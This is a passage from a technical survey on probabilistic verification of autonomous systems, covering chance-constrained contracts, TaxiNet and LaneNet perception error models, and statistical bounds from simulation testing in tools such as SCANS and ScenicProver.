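f ≤ (1 − b)M,

where M is a very large number. Setting b to 1 enforces the constraint, while setting it to 0 allows f to be almost anything. An "always" formula has its own variable, which can be 1 only if the variables for all its steps are 1. For an "or" formula, one of the parts is enough. A formula can be true if the solver finds values for which the variable of the whole formula is 1.

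Li and colleagues check three properties of contracts in this way, including compatibility and consistency. A contract is compatible if some environment can make its assumption true, and consistent if some behaviour can make "assumption implies guarantee" true. For both properties, a solution to the strict constraints proves that the property holds, and if even the lenient constraints have no solution, it fails. If only the lenient constraints have a solution, the check is inconclusive and the engineer has to use a finer approximation.

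Consistency is a weak property. Since the contract is an implication, a solver can satisfy it by picking an initial state that violates the assumption. Even if the solver picks a permitted state, this shows only that the guarantee can be met from that state.

To check refinement, the solver looks for a counterexample. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the first contract assumes that a variable starts between 1 and 2, and guarantees that the variable is at most 1 at step 2 with probability below 0.7. The second contract assumes only that the variable starts at 3 or less, and guarantees that it is at most 2 at that step with probability below 0.6. The second contract refines the first because it allows more starting values and its guarantee is stronger. Any value that is at most 1 is also at most 2, so the probability of being at most 1 must also be below 0.6. A counterexample would be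 a starting value that only the first contract allows, or a behaviour that satisfies the second contract and violates the first. If even the lenient constraints have no such solution, the refinement holds.

Li and colleagues implemented these checks in a tool called SCANS. For a system with 100 state variables, a refinement check took about 20 milliseconds, a twentieth of the time needed with the exact constraints.

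### Three generators, two batteries and a failure

The aircraft in the case study has three generators, two of which supply up to 100 kW and one up to 85 kW. They feed two alternating-current buses, which are shared conductors that distribute power. Converters link these to two direct-current buses, each with ten loads that the controller may switch off and ten that it may not. Batteries make up for shortfalls and store any surplus. Each load's power demand is a normally distributed random variable.

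A fast controller acts about once a second and switches off non-essential loads as soon as a generator fails. A slower controller solves an optimisation problem every ten seconds to decide which generator should feed which bus, trying to keep as many loads powered as possible without wearing out the switches. It uses model predictive control, which means it plans several steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan, measures the new state and plans again. The fast controller applies the slower one's recommendations only when that is safe.

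The contract for the slow controller assumes that each battery starts between 20% and 100% full and that at least two generators are healthy. These are some of its guarantees:

| Requirement | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each battery is at least 30% full | Every step from 1 to 20 | At least 0.95 at each step |
| A battery that starts at 25% or less is at least 40% full | Some step within the first 5 | At least 0.95 at that step |
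| Unhealthy generators stay disconnected from the buses | Every step from 0 to 20 | Certain |

SCANS confirmed that the contract is consistent and generated the controller's optimisation problem. The problem had more than 400 variables, so Li and colleagues used the strict linear constraints. Solving it took 0.05 seconds on average and 0.24 seconds at worst, well within the ten-second cycle.

In every simulation, one of the 100 kW generators was shut down at time 34. The fast controller immediately connected the 85 kW generator in its place and shed loads, because the bus needed more than 85 kW on average. At time 40, the slow controller produced a new plan that alternated the two remaining generators between the buses. Each battery charged while its bus had the larger generator and supplied the missing power while the bus had the smaller one, so all the loads could be switched on again.

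At every step, a battery was at least 30% full in more than 95% of the 500 simulated runs. This agrees with the contract, although 500 runs are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.95 from slightly lower values. If the true probability at some step were 0.94, the observed share would still exceed 0.95 about one time in seven. The simulations also drew the demands from the same normal distributions that the controller assumed, so they test the calculation but not the model of the aircraft. The contract also doesn't give the probability that its assumption holds. If two generators fail, the 0.95 no longer applies, and how often that happens has to be estimated separately.

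### Safe at each step, or safe for the whole run

A battery whose charge is above 30% with probability 0.95 at each step may still be unlikely to stay above 30% throughout. By the union bound, the probability of completing ten steps without a violation could be as low as 0.5. It would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, if the steps were independent, and 0.95 if all the violations fell in the same runs.

| Steps | Guaranteed by the union bound | If steps are independent | If violations fall in the same runs |
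|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The aircraft contract covers twenty steps, so it gives no guarantee that a battery stays above 30% for the whole period. The probability that it does is probably well above 0, since a battery that is low at one step tends to be low at the next, which concentrates the violations in fewer runs. The contract does not imply this, however, and Li and colleagues report the share of successes at each step but not the share of runs with no violation.

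Whether to bound the probability of a violation at each step or over the whole run depends on the harm. If the violation probability is at most 0.05 at each of twenty steps, a battery spends at most one step below 30% on average, which an engineer may well accept if the battery can recharge. A collision ends the run, so a car needs a bound on the probability of a collision at any point in the run. A per-step bound is strong enough for requirements that something happen eventually. If the battery is at least 40% full with probability 0.95 at some fixed step, then at least 95% of runs reach 40% by that step.

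StSTL can also provide a whole-run guarantee if the engineer tightens the constraint at each step. To limit the probability of any violation over twenty steps to 0.05, it is enough to allow 0.05/20 = 0.0025 at each step, which is the simplest way to divide the risk. The margin then rises from 1.645 to 2.81 standard deviations, so with a standard deviation of 0.02, the mean charge must be 0.356 instead of 0.333. Cutting the permitted risk to a twentieth requires only 70% more margin because the tails of a normal distribution are thin. For longer runs, the permitted risk per step is smaller, and the calculation depends more on whether the far tails really are normal.

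### Contracts that hold in a share of runs

Delahaye and Caillaud's levels already refer to whole runs. By their composition theorem, the levels β₁ and β₂ of two components M₁ and M₂ multiply. In the proof, a history of a component's random inputs is correct if the component meets its guarantee under that history whatever its other inputs are. A correct history for M₁ combined with a correct history for M₂ is correct for the whole system. The two sets of random inputs are separate and independent, so the probability that both histories are correct is at least β₁β₂.

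The theorem does not directly cover a planner whose contract treats perception errors as random, because those errors are the perception module's output and no longer an outside input. Delahaye and Caillaud handle this case by adding a wrapper component that passes on either the random value or the real output. The contract does not specify which one, so the planner's guarantee has to hold in both cases.

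Refinement can also have a level. In their example, two suppliers build parts on the assumption that a certain fault never occurs, and the buyer later learns that it can. The buyer avoids writing new contracts by multiplying the system's level by a factor γ, the level at which the old system contract refines one without the assumption. This factor comes from the contracts alone, so it may not match how a particular system behaves when the fault occurs. Subtracting the probability of the fault from the system's level is safe in any case. With two parts at level 0.99 and a fault in 1% of runs, the contract without the assumption holds with probability at least 0.99² − 0.01, or about 0.97.

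Delahaye and Caillaud considered measuring the share of time that a component meets its guarantee, but rejected this because two components' shares do not determine how often both meet their guarantees at once. If each meets its guarantee 95% of the time, both could do so at once anywhere from 90% to 95% of the time. *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) nevertheless covers availability, which is a property of this kind, as well as reliability. All this work still requires someone to estimate the distribution of the random inputs.

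### Contracts with probability intervals

In *Probabilistic Contracts for Component-based Design*, Gössler, Xu and Girault (2010) write contracts as state diagrams based on interactive Markov chains, in which some states wait for an action and others move on at random. Each random transition has an interval of permitted probabilities, such as 0.9 to 1 for a server that answers a request. A special state marks a broken assumption, after which the component may do anything. If two components each satisfy their contracts, their combination satisfies the composite contract. Whenever both components move at random, the composite contract multiplies the corresponding ends of their intervals. The method also merges several contracts for one component, such as one for safety and one for reliability, into one.

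In the case study, a computation must succeed with probability at least 0.999. The processor succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the system retries once. Both attempts fail with probability (1 − p)², which is at most 0.001 if p is at least about 0.9684, so a processor with a reliability of 0.969 is sufficient.

This relies on the stated condition that successive failures are independent, which may be reasonable for brief hardware faults. A second attempt doesn't help a trained network that always computes the same output for the same image, so its reliability remains 0.969. The engineer therefore has to estimate the intervals and also show that one attempt's failure doesn't change the probability that the next will fail.

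### Contracts on timed traces

Hampus and Nyberg want contracts to cover sources of chance such as random hardware failures, ghost objects in sensor data, machine learning and human behaviour. The 2026 journal version of their theory sets out general rules for contracts on systems with inputs and outputs. A trace records how a system evolves in continuous time. A specification consists of timed automata, which accept or reject each trace, and bounds on the probability of acceptance.

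They check whether component specifications together imply a system specification by testing whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. For example, suppose perception meets its specification with probability at least 0.95, braking meets its own with probability at least 0.97, and the system is safe whenever both do. The unknowns are the probabilities of the four possible outcomes (both specifications met, only perception's, only braking's, or neither), which sum to 1. No values satisfy both component bounds while giving the first outcome a probability below 0.92, so the component specifications guarantee a system requirement of 0.92, but not one of 0.93. The calculation does not assume independence, but the 0.95 and 0.97 bounds must be established separately.

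### Contracts for teams of trained agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, so its success probability changes during training. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses contracts to direct that training. Each contract specifies a subtask, a time limit, a required success probability and what the team should attempt next. An optimiser assigns subtasks to agents and sets the required probabilities so that the team reaches its overall target with as little further training as possible.

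The main example is a maze in which a king, a knight and a rook, moving as in chess, press plates to open gates for the king. After about 0.94 million training steps, the king succeeded in only 1% of attempts at one subtask and 55% at another, although the contracts required at least 97%. The optimiser switched the team to another path and later gave some subtasks to different pieces. In three other test environments, with five training runs in each, the trained teams succeeded in every final evaluation.

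A contract's success probability must hold from every position where the subtask can begin, whatever happened before, so the probabilities of successive subtasks can be multiplied without assuming independence. In the final maze plan, the six estimates range from 0.98 to 1.00, and their product is about 0.96. Klukas and Neary estimate each probability from trial runs and do not certify it as a lower bound, so the product is not a guarantee. Standard statistics could put a confidence level on the average success rate over the tested starting positions, but the contract applies to the worst possible starting position.

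## A taxiing aircraft: turning a vision network's test results into a system probability

Model checkers and chance constraints both need error probabilities as inputs. For a vision network, the obvious source is its test results. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives these probabilities from test results for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

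### From 11,108 images to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table that gives, for each true state of the aircraft, the probability of each estimate. To keep the table small, they divide the taxiway into five strips 3.2 m wide and the heading into three ranges: straight (within about 11.67° of the line), negative (−35° to −11.67°) and positive (11.67° to 35°). They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings and counted how often each true range led to each estimate. Machine learning engineers call the result a confusion matrix and compute one routinely. This is the one for heading:

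| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated negative | Estimated positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Negative | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Positive | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities. When the aircraft points straight, the estimate is correct with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, wrongly negative with probability 0.304 and wrongly positive with probability 0.021. TaxiNet gets 70% of all headings right, but it gets 96% of the negative headings right and only 52% of the positive ones. This difference matters because the controller has to steer both ways.

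The table becomes part of a Markov chain, a model that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. At each step, the chain draws an estimate from the table's row for the true state. The controller picks an action for that estimate, and a simple model of the aircraft's motion gives the next true state. If α(s, e) is the probability of estimate e in state s, then

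P(s → s′) = the sum of α(s, e) over all estimates e whose action takes the aircraft from s to s′.

At each step, an aircraft that points straight therefore has a 30.4% chance of being corrected for a negative turn it has not made. The size of the chain depends on the number of strips and ranges, so a network with a thousand times as many parameters would be no harder to analyse.

### How often the aircraft fails

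Boeing's engineers identified two failures. The aircraft has left the taxiway if it is more than 8 m from the centre line, and it has turned too far if its heading is more than 35° off, because it is then difficult to manoeuvre back. PRISM computes the probability that each failure happens at some point during a run of a given length. The aircraft power contract did not give a probability for a whole run.

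Păsăreanu and colleagues also analysed a version with a run-time check. The check uses rules, extracted from TaxiNet's internal neuron values, that tend to hold when the network is wrong. If an image triggers a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After a set number of consecutive rejections, the system aborts, for instance by handing control to the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the check, and the chain for this version uses new tables that count only those images.

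The study shows its failure probabilities as graphs. A recalculation from the confusion matrices and the chain in the extended version of the study gives approximately these values:

| Steps | Failure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 | Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 30 | Leaves the taxiway | 21% | 14% |
| 30 | Turns too far | 25% | 13% |

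Over 30 steps, the check roughly halves the chance of turning too far but cuts the chance of leaving the taxiway by only a third. By the union bound, the chance of either failure is at most 46% without the check and 27% with it. The system would need a much better network or a better controller before anyone could use it.

The check also causes the system to abort some runs. If the system aborts after three rejections in a row, and rejections are independent, it does so with probability 0.179³, or 0.6%, at each step and in about 16% of 30-step runs. This may be acceptable because an aircraft on a taxiway can stop, but the failure probabilities with the check are hard to interpret without the share of runs aborted.

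### Uncertain entries

The table's entries are estimates. With 7,035 independent images, the 0.675 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.664 to 0.686. The tool FACT combines the uncertainty in all the entries into a confidence interval for the failure probability of the whole system. Using fixed numbers, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, while FACT could not get past 4 steps within two hours. After 4 steps, the aircraft has hardly had time to drift to the edge, so the confidence intervals cover only the safest part of a run.

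Even for those 4 steps, the intervals' reliability depends on the study's assumptions, each of which could make the aircraft look safer than it is.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in use, and that this distribution never changes. But TaxiNet's accuracy depends heavily on the light. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that it got 91% of headings right in a bright set of images and 54% in a dark one. A table from mostly bright images would therefore understate the risk at dusk. In the slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu replies that a system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a reasonable defence of using the probability as a screening test,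 which TaxiNet fails, though passing would not settle whether a system is safe.

The images must also be independent draws. If they came in bursts of thirty near-identical frames, 7,035 images would carry about as much information as 235 independent ones, and the interval around the 0.675 estimate would widen to between 0.61 and 0.73. The chain understates the probability of repeated errors because it draws a new estimate independently at every step. In the chain, an aircraft that stays straight has less than a 1% chance of receiving four wrongly negative estimates in a row (0.304⁴), but the chance could be close to 30% if the errors are caused by a skid mark that stays in view.

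To keep the chain simple, Păsăreanu and colleagues draw the position and heading estimates independently, each from its own table. In an example from the slides where this matters, the aircraft is more than 2.7 m off the centre line on the positive side and its heading is also positive. The controller can tolerate an estimate that the aircraft is in the middle or an estimate that it is pointing straight, but not both at once. TaxiNet estimates a positive heading as straight 37.7% of the time. If it also put such an aircraft in the middle 20% of the time, independence would give both errors together a probability of 7.5%, but the true figure could be as high as 20%, because anything that blurs the centre line affects both estimates.

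Separate tables also average the heading errors over all positions, although the network may do worst near the edge, where errors are most dangerous. A single table for position and heading together would avoid both problems. It would have 15 rows, with an average of about 740 images per row. Watson and colleagues later built tables of this kind for TaxiNet.

Finally, the interval analysis assigns zero probability to every transition that never occurred in the tests. In the heading table, TaxiNet never estimated a negative heading as positive in 2,101 images. This error is especially bad because the controller would then steer further in the negative direction. Zero errors in 2,101 independent images are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true probability of up to 0.14%. An aircraft that spent 30 steps with a negative heading could then have a 4% chance of at least one such error.

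### Intervals wide enough to be safe

More images would shrink the confidence intervals, but they would not remove the error that comes from averaging each row of the table over its whole range. Aircraft at 0° and at 11° both count as straight, although the network may be much less accurate at 11°. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) deals with both sources of error using an interval Markov decision process.

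A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with open choices, much like the probabilistic automata in the PRISM rules. In the interval version, each transition has an interval of permitted probabilities instead of a single number. The model checker finds the worst and best cases over all choices and all permitted values, and returns an interval for the probability that the system stays safe. A transition's probability may differ from one visit to the next, as a network's accuracy does when the vehicle moves within a range.

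A transition's probability range can start at 0 only if it also ends there, because the algorithms require a fixed set of possible transitions. An error that never occurred in testing therefore needs a tiny positive lower limit for the model to include it.

Cleaveland and colleagues apply the method to a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. A network reports whether it detects the obstacle. If it does, the controller chooses between no braking, light braking and full braking based on distance and speed, and otherwise the car does not brake. They build the model of the network in three steps:

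1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Compute a confidence interval for the average detection probability in each bin. With 50 bins and a target of 95% confidence overall, the union bound calls for 99.9% confidence in each interval.
3. Fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) for detection probability against distance. In each bin, take the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends.

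In one experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the network with a simulated detector whose true detection probability at x metres is 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). For this detector, two possible bins would give roughly the following intervals, if half the images in each led to a detection:

| Bin | Images | True detection probability | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 m | 1,000 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
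| 34.5 to 35.5 m | 100 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.31 to 0.69 |

For the wide bin, the interval after step 2 does not contain the true probability at either end of the bin, and only step 3 corrects this. The narrow bin hardly needs step 3, but its confidence interval is already wide because the bin contains fewer images.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the final range contains the system's true safety probability with the chosen confidence if two conditions hold. The model of the car's motion and controller must include everything the car can do, and the fitted curve must vary at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. They assume the second condition and report that it largely held in their experiments. A detector with a blind spot between 18 and 20 m would violate it, because a logistic function of distance can't fall and then rise again.

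With the simulated detector and a car starting at 50 m and 20 m/s, the computed range contained the true safety probability for every bin width. Without step 3, it did so only for very narrow bins. The second experiment used YOLO11, a real object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues built the model from 181,000 images collected over 500 approaches at constant speed. They then let the car brake on its own in 500 further runs, of which 330 ended in a crash, so the true crash probability was between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The method's range contained this interval for every bin width, but the result from a model with single estimated probabilities, as in the TaxiNet table, never contained it.

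This is good evidence that confidence intervals and step 3 are worth having. But the 181,000 images come from only 500 approaches, about 360 per approach, so they are unlikely to be the independent draws that the confidence intervals in step 2 require.

Cleaveland and colleagues call the resulting bounds quite conservative for wide bins and leave improving them to future work. With the simulated detector, extending the intervals by only 70% of the amount in step 3 still gave correct ranges, which suggests that some of the width is unnecessary, though the proof doesn't cover this smaller extension. The car in the experiments usually crashes, and a range can contain a 66% crash probability but still be too wide to certify a safe car. Even with no missed obstacles in 1,000 images, a bin would have an upper limit of about 0.8% on the chance of a miss before step 3 raises it. These results are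 for one environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a test of whether such a model still holds in another.

### Perception contracts start from the safe errors

A confusion matrix describes the errors a network makes, and the model checker computes how often they lead to failure. With a perception contract, like those of Miao and colleagues, engineers first work out which errors the rest of the system can tolerate, then determine how often the network's errors stay within that range.

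Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, developed the idea on a vehicle that keeps to its lane using the network LaneNet. They divided the vehicle's possible positions and headings into as many as 160 regions. In each region, they fitted the network's typical estimate and used an optimiser to find the largest safe set of estimates around it. A set is safe if no estimate in it would make the controller's next action take the vehicle further from the centre and direction of the lane. If every estimate falls inside the set for its region, the vehicle provably stays in its lane, and they confirmed this on the controller's program code.

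They then tested how often LaneNet's estimates fall inside the sets, using at least 300 simulated images per region. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true share p and the observed share p̂ satisfy

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

with confidence at least 1 − δ. For N = 300 and δ = 0.1, the subtracted term is 0.062, so if 95% of a region's test images comply, the true share is at least 88.8% with 90% confidence.

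Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading this share as the probability that the system is safe, because they sampled positions and conditions uniformly rather than in proportion to how often they occur on the road. The share also refers to single estimates, and a 20-second drive can involve 400 of them. Even if 99.9% comply, the chance of at least one violation during the drive could be as high as 40%. Many violations are harmless, though. LaneNet almost always broke the contract in the middle of the lane, where the vehicle is safest, because a tracking error of zero can only stay the same or grow.

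Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, removed most of these false alarms by letting the tracking error grow while it is small. Every training image was then safe in 30 of the 40 regions, up from 22. They also replaced the simple sets with decision trees, which a learning algorithm fits to the safe images while a solver searches for unsafe estimates that the tree still allows. On new images from 800 simulated drives, the contracts correctly classified 99.9% of the estimates in the safe regions as safe or unsafe.

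In the other 10 regions, some training images already led to unsafe steering. Many of these regions are at the edge of the road with the camera facing away from the lane, where LaneNet often fails and the controller drives off the road. The safety theorem does not apply to a vehicle that can reach these regions, because it requires the network to meet its contract in every state the vehicle can reach. Watson and colleagues object to perception contracts in general because they give no figure for how safe the system is when the network breaks its contract. The TaxiNet table gives such a figure, though an unfavorable one.

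A contract is more useful for finding the conditions in which the network fails. The set of safe estimates follows from the controller and the vehicle's motion, so it stays the same when the light changes, and engineers can test the network against it one condition at a time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, did this for an aircraft landing by camera and found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe.

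The two approaches can also be combined. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu computed the weakest assumption about the network under which the aircraft stays safe, and turned it into a monitor that stops the aircraft when the sequence of estimates violates it. She then used PRISM to calculate how often the monitor would stop the aircraft with a more accurate and a less accurate network. In this design, the network's error probabilities determine how often the aircraft stops on the taxiway, and safety depends on the monitor and the model of the aircraft's motion.

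## Emergency braking and a drone: combining tests, proofs and supplier specifications

The TaxiNet analysis replaces a vision network with a table of error probabilities and assumes that errors at successive steps are independent. The tool ScenicProver runs a component in a simulator and counts the runs that satisfy the contract, so it needs no such table. Engineers can then combine this count with proofs about simpler components and with specifications from suppliers. Vin and colleagues, who released ScenicProver in November 2025 and have since revised it, tried it on an emergency braking system and an inspection drone.

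### Three kinds of evidence

ScenicProver accepts tests, proofs and assumptions as evidence for a contract. Each yields a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, at a stated confidence level.

Simulation tests are the most widely applicable kind of evidence. An engineer describes the surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. A Scenic program for heavy traffic might give a probability distribution for the gaps between cars. The tool samples a scene from the program, simulates a run and checks whether the trace satisfies the contract.

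An engineer can also write a proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the proof is valid, the contract holds on every trace, so the bound is 1 at any confidence level. This works only for components that use arithmetic and a few simple functions, such as minimum and maximum, so it can cover a braking rule but not a neural network.

Finally, an engineer can assume that a contract holds with a given probability and confidence, for instance because a supplier's data sheet says so.

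### From test runs to a lower bound

Statistical model checking simulates a system many times to estimate the probability that it meets a formal requirement. The runs must be independent draws from one distribution, which is easy to arrange in a simulator because Scenic can draw a new scene for each run. Errors within a run can be strongly correlated, because each run counts only once, as a success or a failure. A network that misreads thirty frames in a row therefore causes no statistical problem here, although it would for the TaxiNet table.

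Vin and colleagues turn the count into a bound with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of n runs succeed, the lower bound at confidence c is the value of p that solves

P(at least k successes in n runs, each with success probability p) = 1 − c.

For 97 successes in 100 runs and 95% confidence, the solution is p = 0.924. A system with a 92.4% success rate would succeed in at least 97 of 100 runs only 5% of the time. The bound exceeds the true success rate only when a campaign's result is among the best 5% of outcomes for that rate, so it is wrong in at most 5% of campaigns.

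If every run succeeds, the equation becomes pⁿ = 1 − c. The drone succeeded in all 1,752 runs of one campaign, so the lower bound on its success probability at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/1752), or 99.61%. At this confidence, it takes about 6.9/ε runs without a failure to show that the failure probability is below ε, which rules out testing alone for very rare failures.

Some tools use weaker statistical methods. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound only if it reaches the stated confidence for every possible true probability. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution does not meet this standard. For example, if a system succeeds with probability 0.99, there is about a 60% chance that fifty runs contain no failure. The interval then contains only the value 1 and misses the true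 probability. Of the eight tools in their survey that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default, but PRISM's simulation mode did not.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Hsieh and colleagues applied to LaneNet, is sound but wasteful. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,444.4,

or 18,445 runs. The Clopper-Pearson method needs at most 9,701. The difference is much larger for systems that rarely fail. From the drone's 1,752 successes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of only 95.6%, and it would take more than 220,000 successes to reach 99.61%. Budde and colleagues advise against using it to estimate probabilities.

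### Stopping when the result looks good

All these bounds assume that the engineer fixes the number of runs before seeing any results. For 99% confidence that a car is safe in at least 95% of runs, the engineer can require 90 runs with no failures, 130 with at most one, or 165 with at most two. A car that is safe in slightly less than 95% of runs has about a 1% chance of passing any one of these tests. But if the engineer starts with 90 runs, extends to 130 if the car fails that test, and then to 165 if it fails again, the car passes about 2% of the time, so the real confidence is about 98%.

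The problem becomes much worse when there is no limit on the number of runs. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an engineer recomputes a common kind of fixed-sample interval after every run, the interval will exclude the true value at some point with probability 1. The paper also identifies this flaw in the correctness proofs of six earlier methods. The Clopper-Pearson interval has the same problem when a tool recomputes it until it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues found that only two of ten tools used a sound method by default when asked for a given precision.

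The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance, using the worst case. Another is to allocate part of the permitted error to a short first campaign and use its rough estimate to calculate how many more runs are needed.

The sequential probability ratio test lets an engineer stop at any time. It compares two hypotheses, for instance that a car is safe in 94% or in 96% of runs. The engineer tracks how much more likely the results are under 96% than under 94%. Each safe run multiplies this ratio by 0.96/0.94 and each failure multiplies it by 0.04/0.06. The car passes if the ratio reaches 100 and fails if it drops to 1/100. It can pass after 219 safe runs in a row, and each failure adds about 19 to the number of safe runs needed. A car that is safe in 94% of runs or fewer has at most a 1% chance of ever passing. If the car's true rate is between 94% and 96%, the test may give either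 answer.

A confidence sequence provides an interval after every run, and with the stated confidence all of these intervals are correct at once. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work internally, gives a simple construction. If δ is the total permitted error, the interval after run n uses

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

These amounts add up to δ over an endless campaign, so the union bound applies. But the interval is wider. After 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, the margin is 9.5 percentage points on either side, compared with 4.3 for Hoeffding's inequality with a fixed number of runs. Kueffner and colleagues developed tighter sequences for Markov decision processes, and their tool needed on average a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best tool.

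Vin and colleagues' soundness theorem assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, but in their case studies they fixed the time instead, at eight hours. This is harmless if a run takes equally long whether or not it fails. They also report bounds at eight points during the braking campaigns. Each bound is valid alone, but an engineer who picked the best one would have less than the stated confidence in it. The bound that uses the sensor specifications, for example, was 93.27% after 15 minutes and 93.10% after an hour.

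### Adding probabilities and multiplying confidences

ScenicProver uses the union bound to compose contracts. If two contracts hold with probabilities at least p₁ and p₂, at confidences c₁ and c₂, their composition holds with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁c₂.

The confidences can be multiplied only if the evidence is independent, meaning that a lucky result in one test campaign doesn't make a lucky result in another more likely. The failures don't have to be independent, so the bound still holds if rain obscures a camera's view and weakens the brakes in the same run.

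Vin and colleagues note that one simulation run can test every contract on the components involved, but bounds from the same runs are not independent. In that case, an engineer can apply the union bound to the confidences as well, with almost no loss. Tools that estimate many transition probabilities already split their permitted error in this way (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, *What Are the Odds?*, 2024).

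Raising confidence takes far fewer additional test runs than lowering the violation probability. For a hundred components, an overall confidence of 99% requires 99.99% for each. This takes only twice as many failure-free runs as 99% would, because the number of runs for confidence c is proportional to ln(1/(1 − c)). Limiting the overall violation probability to 1% requires a limit of 0.01% for each component, which takes a hundred times as many runs as a limit of 1%.

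### Skipping the runs that a proof covers

Vin and colleagues introduce an operator called weak merge, which combines two contracts for the same component under different conditions, such as sunny and rainy weather. The merged contract assumes A₁ or A₂ and guarantees G₁ or G₂. This loses information if the guarantees differ, because the merged contract doesn't specify which one holds. In both case studies, the guarantees are the same.

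Let a be the share of runs in which A₁ holds. If the first contract holds with probability at least p₁ in those runs and the second with probability at least p₂ in the rest, the merged contract holds with probability at least

a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₂.

In practice a is often unknown, so Vin and colleagues implemented a version for cases where the engineer has proved the first contract, which makes p₁ equal to 1. The tool draws a scene and checks whether it meets the conditions of the proof. If it does, the tool counts a success without simulating the run. Otherwise it simulates the run. The Clopper-Pearson bound then applies to the total number of successes.

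This saves time only if the tool can tell from the starting scene whether the proof's conditions hold. Weather can be one of these conditions if it stays the same throughout a run. If the proof depends on assumed specifications, the tool counts successes that nobody has fully proved or tested.

### Emergency braking

The braking contract guarantees that a car stays more than 5 m behind the car in front. It assumes, among other things, that the car starts at a standstill with a large enough gap, and that the car in front never slows down faster than the car behind it can.

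Three sensors measure the gap to the car in front. The radar's specification guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if that car is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's specification guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The perception system outputs the median of the three values. Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that if the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 m of the true gap, so is the median, whatever the camera measures. The conditions for both specifications hold in about 35% of runs.

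| Contract | Evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| The perceived gap is within 0.1 m of the true gap | Radar and laser specifications and a Lean proof where both apply, simulation elsewhere | 95.59% |
| The controller brakes fully if the perceived gap is too small | Lean proof | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car by a stated amount | Assumed | 99% |

The figures for perception (95.59%) and braking (99%) each have 99.9% confidence. Combining them gives 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59% for the car, with a confidence of 0.999², or 99.8%. Without the sensor specifications, eight hours of tests gave 92.55% for perception and therefore 91.55% for the car.

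The 91.55% comes from the same composition, with the same proof for the controller and the same assumed figure for the brakes, although Vin and colleagues describe it as the result of testing the system as a monolith. A test of the whole car would count a run as a failure only if the gap fell to 5 m or less. Many errors in the perceived gap are probably harmless, so it might well give a higher bound than 91.55%. The comparison measures the value of the sensor specifications, and it doesn't show that composition is better than whole-system testing.

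The test counts for the perception system show where the gain comes from:

| | Without sensor specifications | With sensor specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Runs simulated and counted | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs counted as successes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Observed success rate | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound at 99.9% confidence | 92.55% | 95.59% |

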